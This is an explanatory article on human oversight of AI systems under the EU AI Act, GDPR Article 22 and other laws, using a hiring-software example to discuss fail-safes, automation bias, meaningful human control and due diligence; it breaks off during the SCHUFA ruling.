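# Human oversight of AI as a fail-safe and as evidence of due diligence

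## What human oversight, a fail-safe and due diligence mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risks of its use. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. These are AI systems for uses such as hiring or credit scoring, which the Act subjects to its strictest product requirements. Many organisations also write human oversight into their own policies. These organisations rely on the person overseeing the system both as a safeguard that keeps errors from hurting anyone and as proof that the organisation took care.

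Hiring shows both uses. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative employer that asks applicants to record video answers to interview questions. One program transcribes the answers. Another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants and their responses, scores each applicant's fit with the job from 0 to 100 percent. A hiring manager reads the scores, which she may ignore, and decides whom to invite to an in-person interview. The known weakness is the transcription, which is less accurate when the sound is poor and worse still when the applicant's first language is also not English. Transcription mistakes can lower an applicant's score.

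So a capable applicant with a cheap microphone may rank near the bottom of the list. Does the manager's review stop that error? If the applicant complains to a regulator, what does the review prove about how carefully the employer acted? And who controls the decision: the manager, the people who built or bought the software, or nobody in particular?

### What counts as human oversight

Gaube and colleagues developed their framework at a 2025 seminar of researchers from fields including computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Because oversight is deliberate, somebody has to assign the role, train the person and give her a place in the organisation. A colleague who happens to notice an odd score does not qualify. The overseer has to monitor the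 system and intervene when necessary. Her work succeeds to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, which cannot be judged from the number of cases she reviews.

The hiring manager is a reviewer, a person who checks individual AI outputs before or after they take effect. Departing from a score is called an override. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims for a reviewer, in rising order of difficulty. The easiest is handover, where the reviewer takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. For example, a recording may be so garbled that the manager has to watch the video and judge the candidate herself. Error detection is harder because the system shows no obvious sign of failure. The transcript looks plausible, the score is 38, and she has to recognise that 38 is wrong and decide whether to override it. The hardest is synergy, which means correcting the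 wrong scores and leaving the right ones unchanged, well enough that the manager and software together do better than either would alone.

Two rates make these aims measurable. The detection rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers catch and correct. The false override rate is the share of correct outputs that they change. A manager who distrusts every score could have a high detection rate but still do a lot of damage through false overrides.

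Because one manager cannot catch every problem, the framework divides oversight into layers. Real-time oversight covers single outputs. In the hiring case, this is the manager's job, and she has a tool that warns her of bad audio and likely transcription errors. Systemic oversight covers the system's behaviour over many cases. A technician monitors a dashboard of accuracy and fairness measures and can stop the scoring program. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. Compliance officers judge whether a reported problem is a fairness issue, and they can also stop the program. If applicants with a certain accent score lower on average, a technician who compares groups can find the pattern, but a manager who reads one file at a time will probably miss it. However, the technician cannot tell from averages that the software misheard a particular applicant.

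Within each layer, oversight follows the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, and it can fail at any step. The relevant information may never reach the overseer, or she may miss or misread it. She may also understand the problem but lack the authority, skill or time to act.

### In the loop, on the loop, and in control

Engineers and lawyers often describe a person's position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A person is in the loop when the system cannot complete the cycle without her, as when the employer sends no rejection until the manager confirms it. A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself while she watches and can step in, as when the software sends rejections every evening and the manager can halt a batch.

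A person can be "in the loop" or "on the loop" without deciding anything. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point to people in the loop whose whole job is to approve a decision that a computer has already made, which gives an automated process a "veneer of human oversight". A person on the loop can watch and intervene only if the system is slow and intelligible enough for her to act before the harm occurs. Engineers combine fixed operating limits with continuous human monitoring in autopilots, medical infusion pumps and industrial robots, but human error, miscommunication and alert fatigue can still lead to failures.

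Part of the explanation is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Experiments have measured it in radiologists, among others. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, names recruitment as one of the fields where a system's recommendation can steer the person who formally decides. If that person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, which some researchers call quasi-automation.

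Manheim and Homewood also distinguish control from oversight, which laws and policies often conflate. They define control as acting before or during an event to prevent failure. They define oversight as acting after the event, or at the level of policy and governance, to detect failures, repair them or give managers a reason to avoid the next one. Control includes a rule in the hiring software that withholds any score based on a bad recording, and a manager stopping a mistaken rejection before it goes out. A yearly audit of rejected applications is oversight. Oversight meant to prevent harm needs some form of control, because an auditor who finds a fault cannot stop it from recurring unless somebody has the power to change the software.

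Whether a person is part of a system or a check on it depends partly on how one defines the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a quality inspector at the end of a production line, whom a company may describe as either part of the line or an outside check on it. Gaube and colleagues follow the common usage and call all of these roles "human oversight", including overriding and stopping the system. This is convenient, but the term then covers both a person who can stop a job applicant's mistaken rejection before it goes out and a person who finds the mistake a year later, when someone else has the job.

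### Why a reviewer is usually not a fail-safe

In engineering, a fail-safe is a design that puts a system into a safe state when something fails, without anyone having to act. In a safe state, the halted system causes no further harm. The automatic air brake on trains is an old example. Air pressure in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes off. If the train comes apart, the hoses between the carriages separate, the pressure drops, and the brakes stop both halves even if nobody has noticed the accident.

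A reviewer protects people from a wrong score only if she sees it, recognises that it is wrong and changes it. If she fails because she is tired, hurried or away, her failure does not move the system towards safety. The railway air brake had the same problem. Its design was fail-safe except at the step that relied on a person. After coupling two carriages, a shunter had to open a cock at the end of each hose, and shunters who forgot caused accidents.

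An employer can bring its hiring process closer to a fail-safe by changing the default so that no rejection goes out until the manager confirms it. The process then stops if she is absent, but it continues if she confirms rejections without paying attention. Many European trains have a device that makes an emergency stop if the driver fails to work a pedal or button at set intervals. It catches a driver who has collapsed, but not one who works the pedal on time and misses every signal. A manager who clicks "confirm" four hundred times in an afternoon is much like the second driver.

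Stopping also has to be safe. Applicants whose files sit in a queue until the vacancy closes lose the job just as rejected applicants do. In air traffic control, another case that Gaube and colleagues work through, aircraft cannot stop in mid-flight, so many organisations keep a basic backup system with just enough function to land them all. Manheim and Homewood add a case in which a supposed fail-safe tacitly depends on a person. A self-driving car that pulls over and waits for instructions relies on an observer noticing that something has gone wrong. If the operator starts using the same car, with the same software, for deliveries with nobody on board, that observer is no longer there.

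### Due diligence

Due diligence is the care that others can expect an organisation to take, and to be able to show, in finding and reducing the harm it may cause. It requires both conduct and evidence, and an organisation can have one without the other. A manager who catches most of the wrong scores without recording them protects applicants but leaves her employer with little to show a court. If she instead approved every score and signed every form, her employer would have plenty of records even though she had caught no errors.

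Her name on an organisation chart shows that the employer saw a risk and gave somebody the job of dealing with it. Whether she dealt with it is a separate question of what auditors call operating effectiveness, meaning that a control worked in practice over a period, as distinct from being well designed on paper. One way to check is a seeded error test, in which the employer places known errors among real cases, say twenty recordings that the software has plainly misheard, and counts how many the manager corrects. This gives a detection rate, which can't be worked out from her signatures.

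Manheim and Homewood, writing from a safety engineering perspective, similarly argue that stating that there is a human in the loop does not demonstrate meaningful supervision. The organisation has to show which risk the person addresses, under what conditions her work is feasible, how it can fail, and when somebody will review it. They regard such claims, when made without documentation open to outsiders, as indistinguishable from "performative safety-washing". They also concede that after-the-fact methods may fulfil a company's management duties but be insufficient to prevent a loss of control. A company can therefore meet a duty of care, or appear to, with a form of oversight that could not have stopped the harm. The EDPS warns against a related misuse, in which an organisation adds a human to the process to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

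### Meaningful human control

A separate literature on who is in control began with weapons. During the 2010s, diplomats, campaigners and scholars debated autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics doubted that such machines could tell civilians from combatants, held that no machine should decide who lives or dies, and feared a "responsibility gap" in which nobody would answer for a wrongful killing. As a remedy, the campaign group Article 36 formulated the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of the relevant decisions about lethal operations and so remain morally responsible for them.

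The word "meaningful" answered an experience with weaker formulas. Militaries commonly preserved control on paper by requiring an operator "in the kill chain". *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* recounts why critics found that too loose: the operator often lacks a full picture, has little time, and receives information in a form that can bias her choice. At the extreme, she pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on. The hiring manager with her four hundred confirmations is a civilian relative. (Data protection law has a similar-sounding but narrower test, meaningful human involvement, which concerns whether a person had real influence over a decision; without such influence the decision counts as solely automated.)

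The principle won wide support before anyone had worked out what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply the theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They drew on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone acting from a phobia fails the first condition, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended both conditions from individuals to systems of people and machines. The results are two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

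Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The model is Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief has to follow the truth across situations that might have arisen as well as the one that did. A well-known image classifier told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It gave good results on its photographs, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. For the hiring software the test has two parts:

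- If the applicant did not fit the job, the software would not give a high score.
- If the applicant did fit the job, the software would give a high score, across a wide range of circumstances.

A bad microphone is one of those circumstances, and the software may fail the test there. Average accuracy could conceal this, since most applicants may have decent microphones. Another question is which reasons count. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) takes up a distinction between proximal reasons, which are close to the action, and distal reasons, which are further from it, and argues that a system can follow the proximal reasons perfectly while failing the distal ones. For example, the software could achieve the proximal aim of scoring tonight's recordings by the agreed criteria but fail the distal aim of hiring good people without discrimination.

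Tracing requires at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. The same person has to meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a gap that opens when programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. The same gap can open in hiring. Under the AI Act, the provider develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer uses it. The provider's engineers may know all about accents and transcription errors but think the customer is responsible for rejections, while the manager at the deployer knows she is responsible for them but believes the scores.

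Neither condition requires a reviewer for each decision, and participants in the weapons debate disagreed on this point. Peter Asaro and others hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that people can have control from a distance in time and place, because the system may follow the reasons of designers or lawmakers, but they doubt that existing military procedures and training are good enough to secure it. They also warn that meaningful human control does not make an outcome good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it, and so is an employer that deliberately sets its software to mark down older applicants. The term is still vague and contested in law, as *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* observes.

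### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Tracking and tracing apply to the whole arrangement, and they give little help to an employer who wants to know whether a particular manager can do the job. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) address that question in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The first three together amount to moral responsibility, so they summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An employer therefore cannot fairly blame a manager whom it has deprived of power or knowledge. People in that position seem to feel the same way. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt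 less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues contrast it with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that by default ignores what the overseer does. The hiring manager has some causal power, since she can disregard a score and invite whom she likes, but she cannot stop the scoring program, as the technician and the compliance officers can. If the software shows her only the fifty highest scores, she will not see the misheard applicant, so her freedom to override scores cannot help that applicant.

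Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation: what the system is doing, what may go wrong, and which action would help. The manager's warning tool helps with this, and she can always watch the video. But seeing the score can also bias her. Sterz and colleagues note that a person who has seen a system's output tends to pick out the information that agrees with it, and they suggest letting reviewers form a judgement before the score appears. Automation bias adds to the problem and is hard to prevent through design, because it grows with the quality of the system. When a program is nearly always right, it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere, and after a long run without bad consequences the habit can become what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

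Self-control means that the overseer can choose any course open to her and carry it out. Drunkenness and lack of sleep undermine it, and so can a job too dull for any normal person to concentrate on. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exercises with 41 student answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops explored how people experience such work and did not measure how many errors they miss, but a manager with several hundred applicants and a deadline would be in a similar position.

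To have fitting intentions, an overseer must want to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone else's interests. An overseer may be malicious, like a racist who marks down candidates whom a university admissions system ranked highly, but a conflict of roles is more likely. The manager in the hiring case uses the scores to fill vacancies and also checks them for unfairness, and she reports to a group leader on how successfully and quickly she fills the posts. If the only remedy for a biased score is to invite extra applicants who look weaker on paper, her duty as overseer conflicts with her duty as recruiter. Paperwork can also discourage intervention. A reviewer who must file a report after every override, and doubts that she can justify one, may let a score stand even though she believes it is wrong.

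Sterz and colleagues treat all four conditions as matters of degree but don't specify how much of each is enough in a given setting. An employer can at least write down who holds which power, who sees which information and who is responsible for what. When Gaube and colleagues did this for their hiring example, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk that neither would be clearly responsible.

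## Laws that require human oversight

The AI Act requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee (Article 14) and the deployer to choose those people and equip them for the work (Article 26). In July 2026, the EU postponed both duties until at least December 2027 through a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The postponement did not change the substance of the duties, and the European Commission's *Article 14*, part of an online edition of the amended Act, marks no change in that article's wording.

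### What the provider has to build

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The word "effectively" matters because a screen that shows a manager only the scores and a "confirm" button would let her take part in the process but not oversee it.

Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when the deployer uses the system as intended and under misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters particularly for residual risks, which persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. In the hiring example, the provider should therefore improve the transcription of accented speech before relying on a manager to catch the remaining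 mistakes. This order is sensible, but it leaves the manager with the errors that the engineers could not remove, and these may be the hardest to see.

Under paragraph 3, the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build a measure into the product where technically feasible, identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Software that withholds a score when the sound is too poor is a built-in measure. An instruction to watch the video of every applicant who scores below 40 is a measure for the deployer. Unlike the built-in measure, which runs automatically, the instruction works only if the employer gives the manager enough time to follow it.

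Paragraph 4 describes the overseer. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions (the manager knows that a cheap microphone lowers scores);
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly where the system gives recommendations for people to decide on;
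- interpret the output correctly (she knows what a fit of 38 percent measures, and what it leaves out);
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer, the list covers knowledge and power fairly well, self-control only a little, and intentions not at all. A manager could have all five abilities and still be exhausted, or under pressure to fill posts quickly. Article 14 also doesn't require the overseer to achieve any particular result with these abilities. The provider must enable the manager to recognise that 38 is wrong, but the article sets no minimum detection rate. The stop button doesn't make the system a fail-safe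 either, because somebody has to press it.

Only paragraph 5 specifies a number of people. It concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The second person adds less if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

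This rule has a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, wherever the two-person check is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields a false match can lead to an arrest or a refused entry. When police search recorded material, the European Commission's *Article 26* still bars them from making a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on such a system's output. They also need authorisation from a court or a comparable authority, within 48 hours at the latest, unless they are making the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts.

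### What the deployer has to do

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not define these terms. For the hiring manager, authority would have to include at least the power to invite an applicant despite a low score, and support would presumably have to include time. Yet the article does not limit the number of cases per reviewer.

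The law also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. An employer may therefore assign oversight to the same manager who has to fill the vacancies, despite the conflict of roles. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use, so if those instructions require a second look at low scores, skipping that review is a breach in itself. Where the instructions are vague, the employer has more room to decide what oversight means.

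Some of the deployer's other duties support the overseer's work. To the extent that the employer controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. An employer that chooses the recording tool and sets no minimum sound quality might fall short here before the manager sees any scores. The employer must also monitor the system in use. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used according to the instructions, it must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. Because this duty falls on the organisation, it needs a way for a manager's doubts to reach someone who can order the suspension. Banks and other financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules of financial services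 law.

Some deployers must describe their oversight arrangements in writing before they start using a system. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act, includes the Article 27 duty to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how the deployer will implement human oversight, and the deployer must notify the authority of the results. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. An ordinary private employer that scores job applicants must assign a competent overseer, but Article 27 does not cover it and so does not require it to tell the authority in advance what the overseer will do.

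Under Article 25, a deployer can also become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies one substantially, or changes the purpose of another system, including general-purpose AI, so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that turned an ordinary chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants would probably take on the provider's duties under Article 14, including the duty to design for effective oversight. The chatbot's original developer would normally have to help with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

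The Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did weaken a related duty in Article 4, which covers AI literacy, the general understanding of AI among staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures that support its development, but do not have to guarantee any specific level in any individual. Osborne Clarke's text of Article 26 shows no similar weakening. A deployer can therefore satisfy Article 4 with a reasonable training programme, but if the hiring manager still cannot interpret the scores after completing it, she lacks the competence that Article 26 requires.

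### When the duties apply

The Omnibus postponed both starting dates for the high-risk rules. For systems used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, credit scoring, education and border control, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards were late and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules.

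Both new dates still stood in late November 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (20 November 2026) notes that lawmakers fixed the dates without tying them to the publication of standards, and advises companies not to plan on a further extension.

Many systems may stay outside the rules for longer. A high-risk system that reached the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the Omnibus, this test applies to the type and model, so once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling others of the same design without meeting the new requirements. Hiring software first sold in November 2027 and never significantly redesigned could therefore remain in use for years without the abilities listed in Article 14. The exemption is not open-ended for systems intended for public authorities.

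For some products, the oversight duty may come from a law other than the AI Act. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit specific requirements of the Act, including Article 14, where existing product legislation gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must write the corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery regulation so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

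### The duty to keep people aware of automation bias

The least familiar of the five abilities is the ability to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine what it means in law to enable somebody to do this. As far as they know, the provision is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names no other, although overseers are also prone to algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate. The drafting history does not explain the choice. The European Parliament had cited experiments on overconfidence in AI in an earlier opinion, but the final recitals omit that discussion.

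Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot meet the duty just by adding a paragraph on automation bias to the manual, because paragraph 1 demands effective oversight. Giving a warning is the easiest reading for providers, and Laux and Ruschemeier consider it a real risk that they will stop there. In their view, measures to raise awareness have to work, and somebody has to check whether they do. They mention efforts to reduce racial and gender bias in American courts as a partial model. Proposals there include reminders in the work interface, a slower pace of decisions, simpler tasks, and records that may reveal a pattern over time. The analogy is imperfect because psychologists understand automation bias mainly as a problem of attention.

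A provider that takes the duty seriously may also overcorrect. To protect itself, it could design software that constantly prompts the manager to doubt the scores. Her detection rate might rise, but so might her false override rate, which would harm the employer and the applicants whose correct scores she changed. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may in effect have accepted this trade-off because they considered human error more tolerable than a quiet transfer of decisions to machines. This interpretation would explain why the Act singles out automation bias, but nothing in the drafting history they review confirms it.

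The larger difficulty is that the provider controls only some of the causes of automation bias. It designs the interface and writes the instructions, but the bias also depends on tiredness, workload, training, accountability and the social environment at work, most of which the deployer controls. Article 26 does not mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading it together with Article 14, so that the deployer has to enable awareness of the bias as far as it controls the causes. They call this interpretation plausible, but no court has settled it. If courts rejected it, a provider could supply a well-designed warning, an employer could give a manager four hundred files to review in an afternoon, and neither might have broken the duty to keep her aware of the bias.

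Proving a breach would be hard in any case because awareness is an internal state. Courts do infer internal states, such as intent in a criminal trial, but a single decision rarely shows that automation bias influenced it. The manager who confirmed a score of 38 may have trusted the software too much, or she may have watched the video and agreed. Psychologists detect the bias across many decisions, usually in experiments, and re-enacting a workplace as an experiment would be slow and expensive. A standardised test for individuals might help one day, but psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test for unconscious bias, the Implicit Association Test, predicts behaviour. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the only practical route for now. An expert could review the information that the overseers received, or check the time stamps of their decisions for signs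 of inattention.

Even an expert needs to know which decisions were wrong, and people may disagree about that when the question is fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider treats the outcome as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The women's rate of 0.30 is only 75 percent of the men's rate of 0.40, so the result fails the provider's test. But one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal, and the employer may reasonably judge that the process was fair. The overseer is not bound by the provider's threshold, because EU discrimination law relies more on context than on fixed ratios. If she accepts the result, it is difficult to say whether she over-relied on the system or judged correctly.

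This objection is weaker for plain errors, such as the software mishearing an applicant's sentence. Whether that happened has a definite answer, so a seeded error test can supply the known answers and repeated observations that a court case would otherwise lack. The test would still not show why a manager missed errors, since they might be subtle. To attribute her misses to automation bias, an investigator would have to compare her work with that of similar reviewers who judged the same videos without seeing a score.

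Laux and Ruschemeier would leave such details to technical standards, which should refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. They say empirically testing each oversight arrangement could be the gold standard, but doubt that European lawmakers or standards bodies are very willing to accept the cost. A checklist of causes and remedies, verified by psychologists, would be cheaper, but it would also be easier to complete without changing anything.

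They identify a gap that arises before any of these duties apply. A provider can keep its Annex III system out of the high-risk category by assessing it as posing no significant risk, for example because the system is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. The Act sets no standard for the human reviewer's role or for checking that she performs it, even though automation bias can lead her to defer to a system that is only meant to support her decision. The Commission may be stricter about hiring. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance considers a system's actual influence on employment decisions, so a formal human decision at the end does not necessarily keep the system out of the high-risk category.

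### The draft European standard

The technical standards that Laux and Ruschemeier hoped for have been partly drafted. The draft on oversight, prEN 18229-3, became available in Germany on 7 August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards institute. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is responsible for the text. Public comment closed on 7 October 2026, and the committee can still change the draft.

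The draft's table of contents, published by DIN, places oversight within risk management and begins with identifying risk scenarios, followed by a clause on the reaction timeframe. Any reviewer has limited time to act. If the hiring software sends its rejections at six in the evening, the manager has until then to stop a wrong one. Another clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, such as when a system blocks card payments within milliseconds. A further clause covers overload and conflict, which Articles 14 and 26 do not mention.

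The draft then divides oversight measures into three categories:

| Category in the draft | A possible example in hiring |
|---|---|
| Retrospective review | An auditor rereads a sample of last month's rejections |
| Alert-triggered intervention | The manager checks a file after a warning about bad audio |
| Continuous monitoring | A technician watches accuracy and fairness measures on a dashboard |

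Unlike a retrospective review, an alert can come in time to stop a mistaken rejection, but only if the software detects the problem. Separate clauses cover measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, including limitations on residual risk. Depending on their final wording, these clauses could limit how much risk a provider may leave to the deployer's staff.

The draft has two clauses on automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing. The testing clause is more significant because it addresses the point on which Laux and Ruschemeier found the Act weakest. The draft also treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions, and adds another for moving to a safe state. In ordinary usage, a manager disregards a score by leaving it out of her decision, overrides it by substituting her own judgement, and reverses it by undoing something that has already happened,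 such as a rejection. Software that only let her edit the score would give her no way to reverse the rejection. For remote biometric identification, the draft's headings include technical prevention of unreviewed outputs and mechanisms to keep reviewers independent of each other.

If the standard is completed and the EU publishes its reference in the Official Journal, it could give providers a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, explains that a system that conforms to such a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements of the Act. A provider would have a recognised way to show that its product permits effective oversight, and an authority that disagreed would have to explain why following the standard was not enough. The presumption would apply only to the requirements that the standard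 covers. It would provide little evidence of an employer's conduct, because a manager may have four well-designed intervention functions on her screen but no time to use them.

CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards on high-risk systems. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, and were still developing the rest.

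DIN's *Information technology* (2025) also lists a draft of ISO/IEC 42105, international guidance on human oversight of AI systems, as open for comment until 16 February 2026. Companies outside Europe may find it useful, but international guidance does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### Spain's interim guideline

Until the European standards exist, companies have to rely on guidance such as the detailed guideline on Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA. The guideline was developed from a pilot scheme with companies and expert advisers. AESIA (2025) states that it is not legally binding, and the December 2025 edition predates the Omnibus.

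The guideline's most concrete proposal is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether the people overseeing it notice. In one example, an AI system for insulin pumps proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to recognise the mistake, mark it and enter the right dose. The provider would supply this function, and the deployer would use it before launch and for training. This is a seeded error test, except that AESIA confines it to test environments because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real one. The precaution is understandable for insulin, but it means that the test measures doctors during a training exercise, when they may pay closer attention than on an ordinary working day.

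AESIA's guideline recommends closer oversight than Article 14 requires. The article allows a high-risk system to act by itself while a person watches, provided that the oversight is effective and proportionate. The guideline does not particularly recommend that arrangement for high-risk uses, because a correction may come too late to undo the damage to someone's rights. It usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when the volume is high. But reviewers tend to validate by reflex when the volume is high, so an employer that followed the advice without hiring more of them might get very little scrutiny of any decision.

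### Duties outside the European Union

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is the closest parallel to the European law. Businesses that provide "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring and loan screening, must arrange for people to manage and supervise the system. They must also take measures for risk management, explanation and user protection, and document what they have done. The statute does not list what a supervisor must be able to do, so it is less detailed than Article 14 on what separates a capable supervisor from a nominal one.

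Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is narrower, since it is an administrative policy for the federal government. A department must complete an impact assessment, which places its system on one of four levels. Systems at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement, but at the two higher levels, where the effects are difficult or impossible to reverse, a human must make the final decision. Article 14 generally requires only that people be able to intervene. The Canadian rule is easier to check than the European one because an auditor can see whether an official signed, although the signature does not show whether the official considered the case or simply accepted the system's recommendation.

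California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI to review whether a treatment is medically necessary. The AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make the determination, and that person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The law sets no minimum time for reading the file, but a patient who challenges a denial can ask whether the reviewer considered each of these.

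## When human review takes a decision outside the rules

Some laws apply only when software makes a decision with little or no human involvement. By adding a human reviewer, an employer can avoid duties under these laws, such as telling applicants that software rejected them or giving them a way to contest the result.

Suppose the employer in the hiring example has 400 applications. Spending five minutes on each file would take the manager about 33 hours, while spending five seconds clicking "confirm" on each would take about 33 minutes. An employer that could pass off the clicks as review would save the working time and escape the duties. Every law of this kind therefore needs a test that distinguishes reading from clicking, and someone to apply it. In practice, the employer is usually the first to apply the test, and it does so to its own review process.

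### Article 22 of the GDPR

European data protection law contains the best-known rule that can stop applying when a human reviews the decision. It goes back to a 1978 French law, which barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assess human behaviour. A 1995 EU directive extended the idea beyond the courts, and since May 2018 it has applied as Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

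In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) sets out three conditions for the article to apply. There must be a decision about a person, it must be "based solely on automated processing", and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's own examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention".

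An organisation may make a decision that meets all three conditions only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. It must also disclose that it decides automatically and give meaningful information about the logic involved. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

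If the hiring manager really makes the decision, Article 22 no longer applies and the employer does not have to meet these requirements. The employer still needs a lawful basis for using the applicants' data and must still comply with discrimination law. Human review before a decision therefore takes the case outside Article 22, while review afterwards is a remedy for people whose cases the article covers.

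Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities first adopted in 2017, human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if it is meaningful. A decision therefore stays within Article 22 if the reviewer approves every score. If any human click counted, the article would be easy to evade. The authorities also read the article as a prohibition, so it protects an applicant even if she does not object.

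### The SCHUFA ruling

In 2023, the EU Court of Justice dealt with a harder case, in which one company produced the score and another made the decision. A lender in Germany had refused somebody a loan after receiving an unfavourable assessment from SCHUFA, a large credit agency. When the applicant asked SCHUFA for an explanation, it disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

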